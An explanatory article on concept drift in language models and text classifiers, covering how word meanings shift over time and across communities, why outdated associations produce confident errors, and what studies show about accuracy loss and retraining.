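# Concept drift in deployed language models: how changed word usage breaks learned associations, and when fine-tuning repairs them

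## What is concept drift, and how do words change their meaning?

Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between the inputs a model receives and the correct outputs for them. In language, it often happens because people start using a word differently. Suppose a company trains a sentiment classifier, a program that sorts texts into positive and negative, on reviews whose writers used "sick" to mean ill or disgusting. The classifier learns to associate "sick" with complaints. Later, the company runs the unchanged classifier on reviews of concerts and skateboards in which "sick" means excellent. It labels these positive reviews negative because the association it learned no longer holds.

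Engineers dealt with concept drift in spam filters, fraud detectors and sales forecasts long before language models existed. Language models are especially vulnerable to it because much of what they learn is which words occur together.

### How a language model is built and deployed

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set these weights in stages. During pretraining, the model predicts missing or upcoming words in a very large amount of unlabelled text, and after each batch of predictions the training procedure adjusts the weights to give the correct words higher scores. The model learns how words are used from their context, without being given definitions. If "sick" mostly appears near "fever", "hospital" and "tired", the weights come to reflect its association with those words. In fine-tuning,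 developers train the model further on a much smaller set of examples of one task, such as ten thousand reviews that people have marked as positive or negative.

After training, developers usually deploy a language model with frozen weights, so the new text it processes doesn't change them. The training cutoff is the date of the newest text in the training data. A fine-tuned review classifier has two such dates, because its pretraining text and its labelled reviews may end in different years.

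Developers can turn the same pretrained model into a classifier, which returns one of a fixed set of labels, or a chatbot, which writes free text and will also label a review if a user asks. Both start from the same learned associations, which are often out of date for youth slang. 404 Media's *AI Models And Parents Don’t Understand ‘Let Him Cook’* covered a 2025 paper by Manisha Mehta, then about to enter ninth grade, which found language models unfamiliar with phrases such as "ate that up" and "secure the bag". Developers have since replaced those models, but the new ones also have training cutoffs.

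### Three ways the data can change

Write x for a text and y for its correct label. P(x) is how often each text turns up, P(y) is how often each label is the right one, and P(y|x) is the probability that label y is right given text x. A classifier is in effect an estimate of P(y|x), made from the texts of its training period. Three things can then go wrong:

- **Covariate shift**: P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. A bookshop starts to sell headphones, and its reviews fill up with batteries and bass. "The battery died in a week" was always a complaint. The classifier has just seen very few sentences like it.
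- **Label shift**: P(y) changes while P(x|y), the way people write when they are pleased or displeased, stays the same. A faulty batch leaves the factory and negative reviews rise from a tenth of the total to half, though angry customers write as angry customers always did.
- **Concept drift**: P(y|x) itself changes. "This board is sick" used to be a complaint and is now praise.

The boundary between label shift and concept drift needs some care. Suppose "okay" occurs in 20% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones. While nine reviews in ten are positive, a review containing "okay" is positive with probability 0.18/(0.18 + 0.04), or about 82%. Once only half are positive, the figure drops to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.20), or about 33%. The best guess has flipped although nobody uses "okay" any differently. So label shift can move P(y|x) too. The difference lies in P(x|y), which holds still in the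 faulty-batch case but changes when happy customers take up "sick" as a word of praise. It matters for the repair as well: someone who knows the new proportions of positive and negative reviews can correct for label shift by rescaling the model's output probabilities, without teaching it anything about words. (Many writers use "concept drift" or "data drift" loosely for all three.)

Real changes in usage tend to combine concept drift with a change in P(x), the distribution of input texts. When "sick" turns into praise, phrases like "sick guitar solo" also become more common, which changes P(x). A model that reads the whole sentence may well classify such a review correctly, because the words around "sick" suggest enthusiasm. In a pure case of concept drift, a text like "This board is sick" keeps the same wording while its meaning changes, and it contains no other clues to the new meaning.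 A classifier's worse performance on newer text therefore does not by itself show that any word has changed its meaning.

Drift also varies in timing. Sudden drift takes days or weeks, as in early 2020, when "corona" in most people's messages came to mean the virus instead of the beer. Gradual drift takes years, and the new use becomes more common while the old one is still around. The old training data doesn't become wrong on any particular date, and for a long time each label is right for some of the texts. In recurring drift, earlier uses return. "Ready for finals" is about exams in December and May and about basketball in June, so a developer who discards last year's examples as outdated will need them again.

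### How words get better or worse

Linguists call a shift towards a more positive meaning amelioration and a shift towards a more negative one pejoration. "Silly" is a standard example of pejoration. Its medieval ancestor meant blessed or happy, and the word later came to mean innocent, then pitiable, and finally foolish. In *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora*, Hamilton, Clark and colleagues (2016) tracked several more changes in polarity over 150 years of American English. "Lean" lost its association with weakness and came to be used more like "muscular". "Pathetic" was once used much like "passionate" but is now closer to "weak". "Sorry" went from a grave word ("in a sorry state") to a neutral conversational marker ("sorry about that"), a loss of force that linguists call bleaching.

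Words can change meaning slowly, as "terrific" did after first meaning "causing terror". Oda, Takamura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features*, cite the Oxford English Dictionary for the sense "amazing" from about 1871. Yet when they compared American texts of the 1910s with texts of the 2000s, "terrific" had the largest positive shift of all 8,570 words they examined. Most of the change apparently happened more than four decades after the new sense appeared.

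Many words change meaning without becoming more positive or negative. In the same comparison, "explorer" lost much of its association with people because of Internet Explorer, and "warming" gained social and political connotations from "global warming". Such changes would have little effect on a sentiment classifier but could mislead one that sorts texts by topic.

Old and new senses can also coexist as long as different groups keep using them. Hamilton and colleagues built separate sentiment word lists for the 250 largest communities on the forum Reddit, using comments from 2014. "Soft" was positive in a community devoted to women's perspectives and negative in one devoted to sports, while "crazy" and "insane" were negative in the women's community but not in the sports one. Communities that disagreed over values could still agree on the sentiment of words. The women's community and a "male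 empowerment" forum that often attacked it had a rank correlation of 0.58 on their most charged shared words (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.41 between the women's community and the sports one.

For a deployed model, P(y|x) therefore depends on who is writing as well as when. A classifier can encounter an unfamiliar use of "soft" because a new group of customers has arrived, even if no word has changed its meaning. To the operator, this looks much the same as a change in meaning.

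### How common changes of polarity are

The best-known estimate is from the historical half of the 2016 study, in which Hamilton and colleagues found that more than 5% of sentiment-bearing words had switched from positive to negative or the reverse. More than 25% of all words had changed their sentiment label, counting moves into and out of neutral.

Nobody can ask readers of 1850 how a word felt to them, so the researchers inferred it from the company each word kept. They worked with the Corpus of Historical American English, which holds about 20 million words per decade, and proceeded as follows:

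1. For each decade they counted which words occurred within four words of each other and compressed the counts into a list of 300 numbers per word. Words used in similar surroundings got similar lists.
2. They linked each word to its nearest neighbours, which produced a network.
3. They picked ten positive seed words ("good", "lovely", "excellent" and so on) and ten negative ones ("bad", "horrible", "poor"), having checked in the Oxford English Dictionary that the sentiment of these had stayed put.
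4. They simulated random walks through the network from each set of seeds. A word that walks from the positive seeds reached more often than walks from the negative seeds got a higher score.
5. They sorted the words into positive, neutral and negative, and compared average scores for 1850–1880 with those for 1970–2000.

These labels are noisy. The researchers tested the method on the 2000s, where they could check it against a hand-made word list. It scored 53.0 out of 100 on sorting words into positive, negative and neutral, measured by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Giving every word the most common label scored 24.3. With that much error in each period, some words will change label by accident. This affects the 25% figure more than the 5% figure, because a small error can move a word across the edge of neutral, while a complete switch has to cross the whole neutral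 band. The method was better at telling positive words from negative ones, ranking a positive word above a negative one about 84% of the time, so the 5% figure seems more reliable, though still rough.

Even taken at face value, 5% is a slow rate, because the midpoints of the two periods are about 120 years apart. If the changes were spread evenly, about one in every 2,400 sentiment-bearing words would switch completely each year, which would hardly affect a model used for three years. But the corpus is largely published writing, which adopts slang late, and the method gives each word one average score per decade. A word like "sick", whose older sense is still common alongside the slang one, could keep a negative average throughout. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to changes in product reviews or social media posts, where models are often used.

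Oda and colleagues conclude that words shift toward negative meanings more often than positive ones. They took contextual embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents a word in a particular sentence, from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They converted these into 65 features with readable names such as Vision, Happy and Harm, using 535 words that people had rated on each feature. For each word, they subtracted the 1910s average from the 2000s average. About half of the words had moved in a positive direction and about 75% in a negative one. These shares overlap because a word can gain in both respects at once.

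This result is weaker than it looks, and it leaves open which direction is more common. A word counted as moving in a negative direction if any one of seven features, including Pain, Sad and Angry, rose even slightly. It counted as moving in a positive direction if either of two features, Pleasant or Happy, did. If each feature rose or fell independently on the toss of a coin, 99% of words would pass the negative test and 75% the positive one. The features are surely correlated, so those exact percentages do not apply, but having more negative features still makes the negative test easier to pass. The study also checked its method against nine known pejorations, and all nine moved in a negative direction. But if three-quarters of all words do so, that would happen by chance about one time in thirteen. The method does seem able to pick out striking individual cases, especially "terrific".

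### A fast change: "that's AI"

Some changes are much quicker, and one was under way in 2026. On 24 July, Klein's WIRED article *Some Kids Will Never Think AI Is Cool* (2026) reported that many parents on the social network Bluesky had heard their children say "that's AI" to mean "that's BS". Yahoo also reported that the writer Joan Westenberg's 9-year-old used it with classmates to mean "I don't believe you". By 9 August, Lighter had posted about the phrase on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, in *AI = BS* (2026). The Guardian ran an article on it in late September. A Japanese summary of that article, カラパイア's *「それってAIじゃん」 海外の若い世代でAIがデタラメを意味する悪口になっている件* (2026), says children apply the phrase to knock-off merchandise, overblown advertising and their parents' excuses.

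Ryan L. Boyd, a computational social scientist at Vanderbilt University, told Yahoo that this use of "AI" is semantic broadening, in which a specific term becomes a general one. "Plastic" broadened similarly, from a material to anything artificial. The change in "AI" is also a pejoration, because the name of a technology is becoming a word for fake or worthless things.

We don't know how many children talk this way. The mailing-list post quotes Yahoo, Yahoo relies on WIRED, and Klein relies on what parents wrote online, so the reports up to August draw on a fairly small number of anecdotes. Counting would be difficult in any case, because the older use is still common. One reader of カラパイア described showing a child a video of a café where a cat guides the guests. The child's first response was that it was AI, which the reader took as an example of the new insult. The child may just as well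 have been guessing that the video was made with AI.

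## How does a changed word make a trained model wrong?

A naive Bayes classifier is the clearest example of how an outdated association leads to a wrong label. It is an old, simple kind of text classifier that has one number for each word and adds the numbers up.

### "Sick" in a naive Bayes classifier

Suppose a company trains such a classifier on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. "Sick" occurs in 0.9% of the negative reviews and 0.1% of the positive ones. The word's weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two rates, ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20, so "sick" counts towards a negative label. Every other word gets a weight the same way. The sum z of the weights in a review is the logarithm of the odds that the review is positive, and 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it to a probability.

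Now a customer writes a review that contains "sick" and whose other words add up to +1.5. Alone, those other words would give a probability of 0.82 that the review is positive. With "sick", the sum is 1.5 − 2.20 = −0.70 and the probability falls to 0.33, so the classifier labels the review negative, which was the best guess for the training period.

A few years later, "sick" occurs in 0.3% of negative reviews and 0.7% of positive ones. The correct weight for the word is now ln(0.7/0.3) = +0.85, so the correct sum is 2.35 and the same review should get a probability of 0.91. The deployed classifier still adds −2.20 for "sick", so it returns 0.33.

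Whether an outdated weight produces a wrong label depends on the rest of the review. The old classifier labels a review containing "sick" positive only if the weights of its other words add up to more than +2.20, while an up-to-date one would need only more than −0.85. Reviews whose totals fall between these two values get the wrong label. A long, enthusiastic review still gets the right label because its other words outweigh the error, but "This board is sick" has almost no other words to offset it.

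In this example, "sick" occurs in 0.5% of reviews both before and after the change, so counting words would not reveal it. Overall accuracy would also drop by at most half a percentage point, even if the classifier got every review with "sick" wrong.

Naive Bayes is called "naive" because it assumes that, within each class, words occur independently of one another. It therefore gives "sick" the same weight next to "fever" as next to "guitar solo". In their survey *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews*, Gosai, De and colleagues (2026) name "sick" and "fire" as words that may turn from negative to positive, and note that naive Bayes performs competitively on text despite the independence assumption.

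### The mix of senses

The rates in the example changed because people started to use "sick" in a different sense more often. For a word w at time t, we can write this as a sum over the word's senses s:

P(y|w,t) = Σ P(s|w,t) × P(y|w,s)

P(s|w,t) is the share of uses of word w at time t that have sense s, and P(y|w,s) is how often label y is right when the word has that sense. Suppose 5% of reviews that use "sick" to mean ill or disgusting are positive, and 95% of reviews that use it to mean excellent are positive. If the "excellent" sense grows from about 6% of uses to about 72%, the probability that a review containing "sick" is positive rises from 0.10 to 0.70, as in the example, even though each sense is as positive or negative as before.

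In the formula, P(y|w,s) is constant over time, but a word's usual label can change even when its sense does not. "Cash only" means the same in a restaurant review as it did twenty years ago, but a customer who mentions it now is more likely to be complaining. For slang such as "sick", the change in the mix of senses probably matters more.

### When context settles the meaning

Transformers, the type of neural network behind BERT and today's chatbots, have no single fixed weight for "sick". A transformer first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To build a new representation of each token, every layer of BERT then computes attention weights over all the tokens in the text (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022, *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*). These weights add up to 1 and determine how much each token contributes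 to the new representation. The standard version of BERT has twelve layers. After the last layer, "sick" has a different contextual embedding near "fever" than near "guitar solo".

A change in usage can be covariate shift rather than concept drift if the context makes the word's sense clear. A transformer estimates the label from the full text x, so the sum becomes Σ P(s|x,t) × P(y|x,s). If someone writes "that trick was sick" about a skateboarder, the surrounding words almost determine the sense, whatever the year. P(s|x,t) therefore hardly changes over time, and neither does P(y|x). The shift is in P(x), because people write such sentences more often than they used to.

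*Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (2023) gives an ambiguous example, "That salamander is sick!", which may mean that the animal is very cool or that it is ill. The sentence gives no clue which is meant, so the better guess depends on how people were using "sick" at the time. When the word's usual sense changes, the sentence becomes a case of concept drift proper, like "This board is sick".

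Most sentences are somewhere in between, and the context has to be surprisingly strong to keep the label stable. In the example, the odds were about 17 to 1 against the new sense, "excellent", before the change and about 2.6 to 1 in its favour afterwards. Context multiplies these odds, assuming that each sense still occurs in its usual surroundings. If the rest of the sentence is a thousand times as likely with the new sense as with the old one, the new sense has a probability of 98% before the change and over 99.9% after it. If the rest of the sentence is only ten times as likely, the probability rises from 37% to 96%, so the best guess changes from the old sense to the new one.

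Context can turn concept drift into covariate shift, but only if the model has that context. Even "that trick was sick" could be about a cruel prank if the text doesn't mention the skateboarder. A reader often knows who is speaking, in which community and when, while the classifier gets only the words. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) notes that drift may come from hidden variables that nobody can measure directly. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) adds that drift resembles covariate shift when the distribution of an outside variable changes but the links between causes and effects stay the same. The writer's community is such a variable. When customers who use "soft" differently arrive, P(y|x) changes only if x leaves out the writer's community.

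There is some evidence that supplying the missing information helps. *Overcoming Language Variation in Sentiment Analysis with Social Attention* (Yang and Eisenstein, 2015) describes a Twitter sentiment classifier that combines the predictions of five smaller networks. The sum has the same form as the one above, except that the proportions depend on the tweet author's place in a social network, worked out from who retweets or follows whom. One of the five networks learned to score "sick", "ill" and "suck" as more positive than the others did. Average F1 over three test sets rose from 68.4 to 71.2. Replacing the information about each author with random numbers gave a score of 68.5, so the gain came from that information rather than from the more complex architecture. These were small networks without a transformer's pretraining, and a modern model might gain less because it gets more out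 of the text itself.

The date of a text is harder to use than its community as a clue to what a word means. A developer can add "written in 2026" to every input, but a model whose training text ends in 2024 has no examples from which to learn how people use "sick" in 2026.

Covariate shift can also cause errors. A model may misread a word even when a human reader could tell its sense from the context. To read it correctly, the model must have learned the new sense and must give the context enough influence.

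### Why transformers still lean on single words

Fine-tuning changes the weights only as far as the errors on the training examples require. If one word predicts the label well enough, training does little to make the model use the rest of the sentence. This is a form of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a superficial cue that works on the training data and fails elsewhere. When the cue is a particular word, Attanasio and colleagues call it lexical overfitting. In one of their examples, BERT, fine-tuned to detect hate speech, flagged a harmless message containing the words "adore" and "you" because it had tied the word "Girl" to hateful contexts. "Girl" attended mostly to itself, so the rest of the sentence contributed little to its representation.

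Attanasio and colleagues measured the effect with 1,464 artificial English sentences, half of them hateful, that all contained words for women. BERT ranked a hateful sentence above a harmless one about 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding a penalty for narrow attention during fine-tuning raised this to 80%. But on a similar Italian test, both versions did slightly worse than guessing, so widening attention does not reliably fix the problem.

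The clearest experiment for present purposes is by Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*. It imitates a word whose association with a label stops holding:

1. The researchers took 50,000 Amazon reviews and removed some until every remaining review with the word "book" was positive and every one with "movie" was negative.
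2. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, on what was left.
3. They tested it on reviews with the same artificial pattern, where it scored 95.7%.
4. They tested it on ordinary reviews that contained at least one of the two words. Accuracy fell to 53.3%, about what a coin toss would achieve.

A RoBERTa model trained on the same number of unfiltered reviews scored 95.6% on the ordinary reviews. The other words were therefore enough to get the label right, but the model trained on the filtered reviews mostly failed to use them. Retraining on the filtered reviews with a penalty for moving the weights far from their pretrained values gave 91.3% accuracy on the ordinary reviews, so the filtered reviews did contain enough evidence to learn from.

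Chew and colleagues also compared the model's representations of the two words before and after fine-tuning. Before it, the nearest neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music". Afterwards they included "flawed" and "disappointing", while "book" had moved next to "perfect" and "remarkable". The model now represented two neutral nouns much like words of blame and praise. This was an extreme case because the pattern in the training data had no exceptions, but the words moved in the same directions when the pattern held for only 80% or 90% of reviews. The example above is similar, since 90% of the reviews with "sick" were negative.

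Other tests also suggest that models rely heavily on keywords. Taware, Varat and colleagues (2021), in *ShufText*, randomly shuffled the words of each text and found that classifiers usually kept the original label. A person could often guess the label of a shuffled review too, which weakens this evidence. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, replaced suspicious words with near-synonyms. In a complaint about a container that let bread go stale, changing one "bread" to "loaf" turned the predicted label from negative to positive. They chose such cases for their large effect, so the example shows that a single word can decide the label, but not how often this happens.

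A model that uses context can still follow a shallow rule. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes shortcuts in which a word predicts the label only when combined with another word. People find these harder to spot, but a deep network learns them easily. A model might learn that "sick" is positive near "trick" and still get "sick" wrong near "salamander".

A classifier can depend on surface patterns that go with a label in one task and not in another. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searched for such patterns, then tested whether the model depends on them. For each pattern, a language model rewrote texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and the researchers measured how far the classifier's prediction moved. In toxicity detection, BERT and RoBERTa depended on all ten patterns tested, six of which contained words for groups of people. BERT was right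 on 92.6% of comments overall but on only 59.0% in its worst group, where a group might be the harmless comments, or the toxic ones, that mention a particular identity. In sentiment classification, BERT depended on none of the 13 patterns, and removing one changed the predicted probability by less than a percentage point on average.

This result suggests that BERT doesn't need any particular sentiment word when other words in the review express the same opinion. That fits the naive Bayes example, where other evidence outweighed the bad weight. But the rewritten texts kept their original sentiment, so the test doesn't cover a review in which a familiar negative word, such as "sick", has become the main expression of praise. It also used a single training run of one model. I think long reviews are fairly safe and short posts much less so.

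Methods against shortcuts are also unlikely to solve the problem, because "sick" was not a shortcut when the model learned it. Wang and colleagues distinguish "genuine" words, which affect the label, from "spurious" ones such as "Spielberg", which happens to occur in many positive film reviews. One of their tests is whether a word stays useful across datasets. "Sick" would have passed this test on reviews of films, restaurants and kitchen goods from the same year, then become misleading in all three. Comparing reviews from different years may reveal the instability, but the word still carries information that the developer wants to keep. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reports a related difficulty with a training method that favours cues whose relation to the label is stable across settings. The method rejected shortcuts such as markers of dialect,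 but the penalty for instability had to be tuned carefully for words with real meaning for the task.

### Why the errors can be confident

A classifier's confidence is an estimate based on its training period. If the evidence from the other words in "This board is sick" adds up to zero, the old naive Bayes classifier gives a 90% probability that the review is negative. After the change, an up-to-date classifier would give a 70% probability that it is positive, so the old classifier is more confident in the wrong label than the up-to-date one would be in the right label. If the review contains "sick" twice and the old classifier counts both, its confidence in the negative label rises to almost 99%, because it treats the repetition as independent evidence.

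Transformers have a similar problem. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) fine-tuned five of them on eight classification datasets and found that fine-tuning raised the models' confidence in incorrect predictions as well as correct ones. They counted a prediction as "shortcut-cued" when the words that contributed most to it were also among the 5% most strongly tied to that label in the dataset. Between 51% and 97% of predictions met this test, depending on the model and the dataset. The definition is broad enough to count "awesome" in "This is awesome!" as a shortcut, although most people would call that understanding the sentence. It is still useful here because a word like "awesome" stops working as a cue if its meaning changes.

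Expected calibration error, the usual check on confidence, would not reveal the risk. It sorts predictions by confidence, compares the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps. On a set of news articles, all five models had an error of 0.01, close to perfect, while 92% to 97% of their predictions were shortcut-cued. The models could still err when a cue pointed to the wrong category. For example, a report that the United States wanted better relations with "oil-rich Venezuela" was classified as business instead of world news. A low calibration error shows that confidence matched accuracy on that test set but, as Bihani and Rayz argue, it does not show that a model's decision rules are reliable. If the test set comes from the same period as the training data, the old associations hold in both, so the result does not indicate how the model will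 perform after they change.

### Unknown words, unknown senses and unlikely ones

Changed usage can make a model wrong in three ways, which need different repairs. A survey by de Sá, Da Silveira and Pruski (2024) separates newly coined words from new meanings of existing words. For a model, the new meanings divide further into those it has learned and those it has not.

A trained model has little or no information about a newly coined word. A naive Bayes classifier skips it. A transformer breaks it into familiar pieces and builds a representation from those and the context, which may or may not match the word's meaning. This is often the mildest of the three failures, because missing evidence does less harm than misleading evidence. In the review whose other words add up to +1.5, skipping a new word of praise leaves the probability at 0.82, and the label is still right. "Sick" with its old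 weight lowers the probability to 0.33.

A familiar word used in a sense absent from the training data is more dangerous, because its spelling doesn't signal the change. The model treats every use as the old one, as a British classifier might have done when "gammon" went from a kind of ham to an insult. A current example for models with a training cutoff before 2026 is "that's AI" used to mean "that's BS". Phrases can also gain new senses. "Ate that up", from Mehta's study of youth slang, consists entirely of words that appear millions of times in any model's training data.

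In the remaining case, the model has learned the new sense but assigns it too low a probability. It may label "What a run, that trick was sick" correctly and still label the salamander sentence negative, because it estimates that "sick" means "excellent" in 6% of uses, when the true share is 72%. The model only has to learn how often people use the word this way, and a hint about the speaker or the community might be enough.

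A developer can try to tell the last two apart by testing the model on sentences whose context makes the word's meaning clear. If the model gets these right and fails only on sentences without such context, it has learned the sense but gives it too little weight. If it fails on both, the sense may be missing. Alternatively, the model may have learned in pretraining that "sick" can be praise, and fine-tuning on old reviews may then have pushed the word towards the complaints, much as it pushed "movie" towards "disappointing". Testing the pretrained model on the same sentences, for example by having it fill in a blank after "That trick was sick, it was", would help to distinguish these two explanations.

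## How much accuracy do text classifiers lose as language changes?

Measured losses range from zero to about a fifth of a classifier's score. Much of this variation comes from differences between tasks, but some comes from how researchers measure the loss. One method is to compare an old classifier's scores on older and newer texts. If the newer texts are harder, the score falls even when nothing the classifier learned is out of date. A better method is to test an old classifier and a recently trained one on the same new texts, so that the difference in their scores reflects the age of their training data rather than the difficulty of the texts.

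The measurements below date from 2018 to 2023, and the models in them are far weaker than those of 2026.

### Predicting newer text

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained a language model with 287 million weights on text up to September 2017 and tested it on news articles and scientific abstracts from 2018 and 2019. They then trained the same kind of model on an equal amount of text that included other articles from those two years, and gave it the same test.

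The comparison used perplexity, exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p), where p is the probability the model gave to each of the N words in the test text. A perplexity of 21 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 21 equally likely words. On a public collection of news, the outdated model had a perplexity of 22.45 and the up-to-date one 21.11, a difference of 6%. The difference was 8% on scientific abstracts and 16% on a larger news collection. It was larger on that news collection partly because 35% of the up-to-date model's training text came from the test years, compared with 6% for the public news collection. In all three collections, the gap tended to widen the longer after the outdated model's training period the test texts were written.

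Performance worsened fastest on proper nouns and numbers, and faster on articles about politics and sport than on those about lifestyle. Lazaridou and colleagues also identified 287 words, such as "Novichok", that were common in the test articles but absent from the training text or at least five times rarer there. The outdated model's perplexity on these words was 110, compared with 22 on all words. It was 695 the first time such a word appeared in an article but 76 the second time, if the first occurrence was still in the model's context. So a model can partly adapt within a single article, although it may be copying a word without having learned what it means. It can rarely adapt this way in a short post, which seldom repeats a new word.

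However, perplexity is a poor guide to a classifier's accuracy. A model that classifies reviews, for example, never has to predict the name of Brazil's president. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (Agarwal and Nenkova, 2022) cites work by Röttger and Pierrehumbert in which even big changes in perplexity could accompany small changes in classification performance.

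### How long classifiers last

Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022), in *Building for Tomorrow*, trained classifiers on each year of three datasets and tested them on every year, earlier and later. They then averaged the scores by the number of years between training and test. The datasets were:

- tweets about gender equality from 2014 to 2019, which the classifier had to sort into support and opposition
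- general tweets from 2013 to 2020, sorted into positive and negative
- Amazon book reviews from 2000 to 2018, sorted into one-star and five-star reviews

Each year had the same number of texts and the same proportions of the two labels, so any loss in accuracy cannot be due to label shift.

The gender-equality classifiers' scores fell fastest. Even the best of them, built on BERT, lost more than 10% of its score on tweets five years newer than its training data, and more than 15% on tweets five years older. These two figures are less certain than those for shorter gaps because only one pair of years, 2014 and 2019, is that far apart. Scores fell only slightly on the general tweets. On book reviews, scores on later years stayed level or rose a little, although some gaps were longer than a decade.

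The choice of classifier made little difference to these trends. Alkhalifa and colleagues tried six ways of representing words and six classification algorithms, from naive Bayes to neural networks. Within each dataset, the scores mostly rose and fell together. The algorithm that scored best on texts from the same year as its training data usually also scored best on later texts.

One weakness is that the researchers labeled the tweets without reading them, inferring stance from hashtags and sentiment from emojis. If people started using a hashtag ironically, or an emoji in a new way, the label would be wrong and a correct prediction would count as an error.

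### Evidence that some tasks hardly age

Agarwal and Nenkova distinguished the two measurements described above, calling a fall in one model's score over time "deterioration" and the gain from training on newer data "adaptation". They divided four English datasets into periods, trained models on each period and tested them on all later periods. The table shows their results for RoBERTa. They trained the old model on labels from the first period and the recent model on labels from the last period before the final test. Scores are F1 out of 100.

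| Task | Old model, first test | Old model, final test | Recent model, final test | Cost of old labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in tweets, 2014–2019 | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 2.2 |
| Restoring capital letters in news, 1987–2004 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 1.2 |
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews, 2001–2018 | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 | 5.0 |
| Sorting news by subject, 1987–2004 | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 | 8.4 |

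On two of the four tasks, the old model scored higher on the final test than on its first. The sentiment model's score, for example, rose by four points. This is good evidence that not every deployed classifier steadily gets worse.

Yet the recent model beat the old one on all four tasks. The old sentiment model's score rose because later reviews were easier to classify, but it was still five points lower than it would have been with newer labels. The name-finding result probably has a similar explanation, since tweets became longer and contained more names after Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017. On the task of restoring capital letters, by contrast, the old model lost 3.1 points over time. Newer training data recovered only 1.2 of them, so most of the drop seems to come from harder text.

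The study may also understate how much accuracy a deployed model would lose. RoBERTa's pretraining text ran to 2019 and overlapped with every test period, so only its labelled examples were old. A company that deploys a classifier today will use it on text newer than both its pretraining text and its labelled examples. Agarwal and Nenkova also tested two older sets of word representations, whose pretraining text ended before the final period of Amazon reviews, and the scores did not fall there either. This suggests that sentiment classifiers may hold up on text newer than their pretraining data. Scores for news sorting fell over time despite the overlap, so recent pretraining doesn't prevent the problem on every task.

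### The LongEval task and the importance of a comparison

The 2023 LongEval competition tested sentiment classifiers on tweets from 2016, 2018 and 2021. Competitors received about 50,000 automatically labelled tweets from 2016, while people had labelled the test tweets. A University of Bath team had the highest overall score, with a model called T5. Medina-Alias and Şimşek (2023), in *The Temporal Persistence of Generative Language Models in Sentiment Analysis*, compared T5 with RoBERTa and several versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. They fine-tuned some models on the 2016 tweets, but gave the largest GPT-3 only a written instruction with either fifteen labelled tweets (few-shot) or none (zero-shot). The scores are macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1.

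| Model | 2016 | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, base version, fine-tuned | 0.727 | 0.670 | 0.687 |
| T5, large version, fine-tuned | 0.747 | 0.682 | 0.725 |
| GPT-3, small version, fine-tuned | 0.720 | 0.682 | 0.675 |
| GPT-3, largest version, few-shot | 0.728 | 0.664 | 0.656 |
| GPT-3, largest version, zero-shot | 0.706 | 0.632 | 0.647 |

Every model scored lower on the 2018 tweets than on those from 2016, probably because the 2018 tweets were harder. Outdated training data is a less likely explanation. The zero-shot model was not trained on labelled tweets from 2016, yet it lost about 10% of its score between 2016 and 2018, more than RoBERTa's 8%. Its pretraining data was not obviously too old either, because the web crawl used for GPT-3 covered 2016 to 2019, according to Lazaridou and colleagues. Three of the five models also did better on the 2021 tweets than on those from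 2018, which is hard to explain by outdated training data alone.

Another possibility is that the zero-shot model, which often answered "neutral" although that was not one of the two permitted labels, did so more often on the later tweets. A classifier trained on tweets from 2018 would have helped to settle this, but the competition provided no labelled training data from that year. Its results therefore rank the models fairly well but do not show how much accuracy any of them lost through outdated training.

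Medina-Alias and Şimşek also tracked T5 during fine-tuning. After a few hundred training steps, it had learned to give only the two permitted labels. Further training on the 2016 tweets lowered its scores on the later tweets. They suspect the model was losing useful knowledge from its pretraining.

### A classifier that hid a fall in support for vaccines

A moderate loss of accuracy can matter a great deal if the errors go in one direction. For *Addressing machine learning concept drift reveals declining vaccine sentiment*, Müller and Salathé (2020) collected 57.5 million English tweets about vaccination from July 2017 to October 2020. Annotators labelled 11,893 of them as positive, neutral or negative towards vaccines. The researchers trained a series of classifiers, each on 1,600 labelled tweets from the preceding 360 days, and tested each on all later periods.

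The losses were irregular. The first classifier, built with the simple text-classification program FastText, fell 5–10% below its initial score, recovered completely in autumn 2019, and was about 20% below the initial score in early 2020. BERT classifiers scored higher but lost about the same proportion. Nearly all of the decline was in recognising negative tweets, whose content was also changing faster than that of positive ones.

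Müller and Salathé then used the classifiers to track public opinion, as a health agency might. They counted each positive tweet as 1, each neutral one as 0 and each negative one as −1, and took the weekly average. The FastText classifier from August 2018 showed opinion improving slightly until 2019 and then staying level. Classifiers retrained every 90 days showed opinion falling from mid-2019 and falling further in 2020. By the end, the old classifier's average was 0.3 higher than that of the retrained ones. An error of that size would result if 15% of all tweets were negative but labelled positive, or if 30% were negative but labelled neutral. The old BERT classifier's average was also too high, but by less.

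The old classifiers skewed the average sentiment because they were worst at recognising the group that was changing fastest. Many of their errors would have cancelled out if they had mislabelled positive and negative tweets equally often. An agency relying on the 2018 FastText classifier would have missed the decline in sentiment just as new vaccines were on their way.

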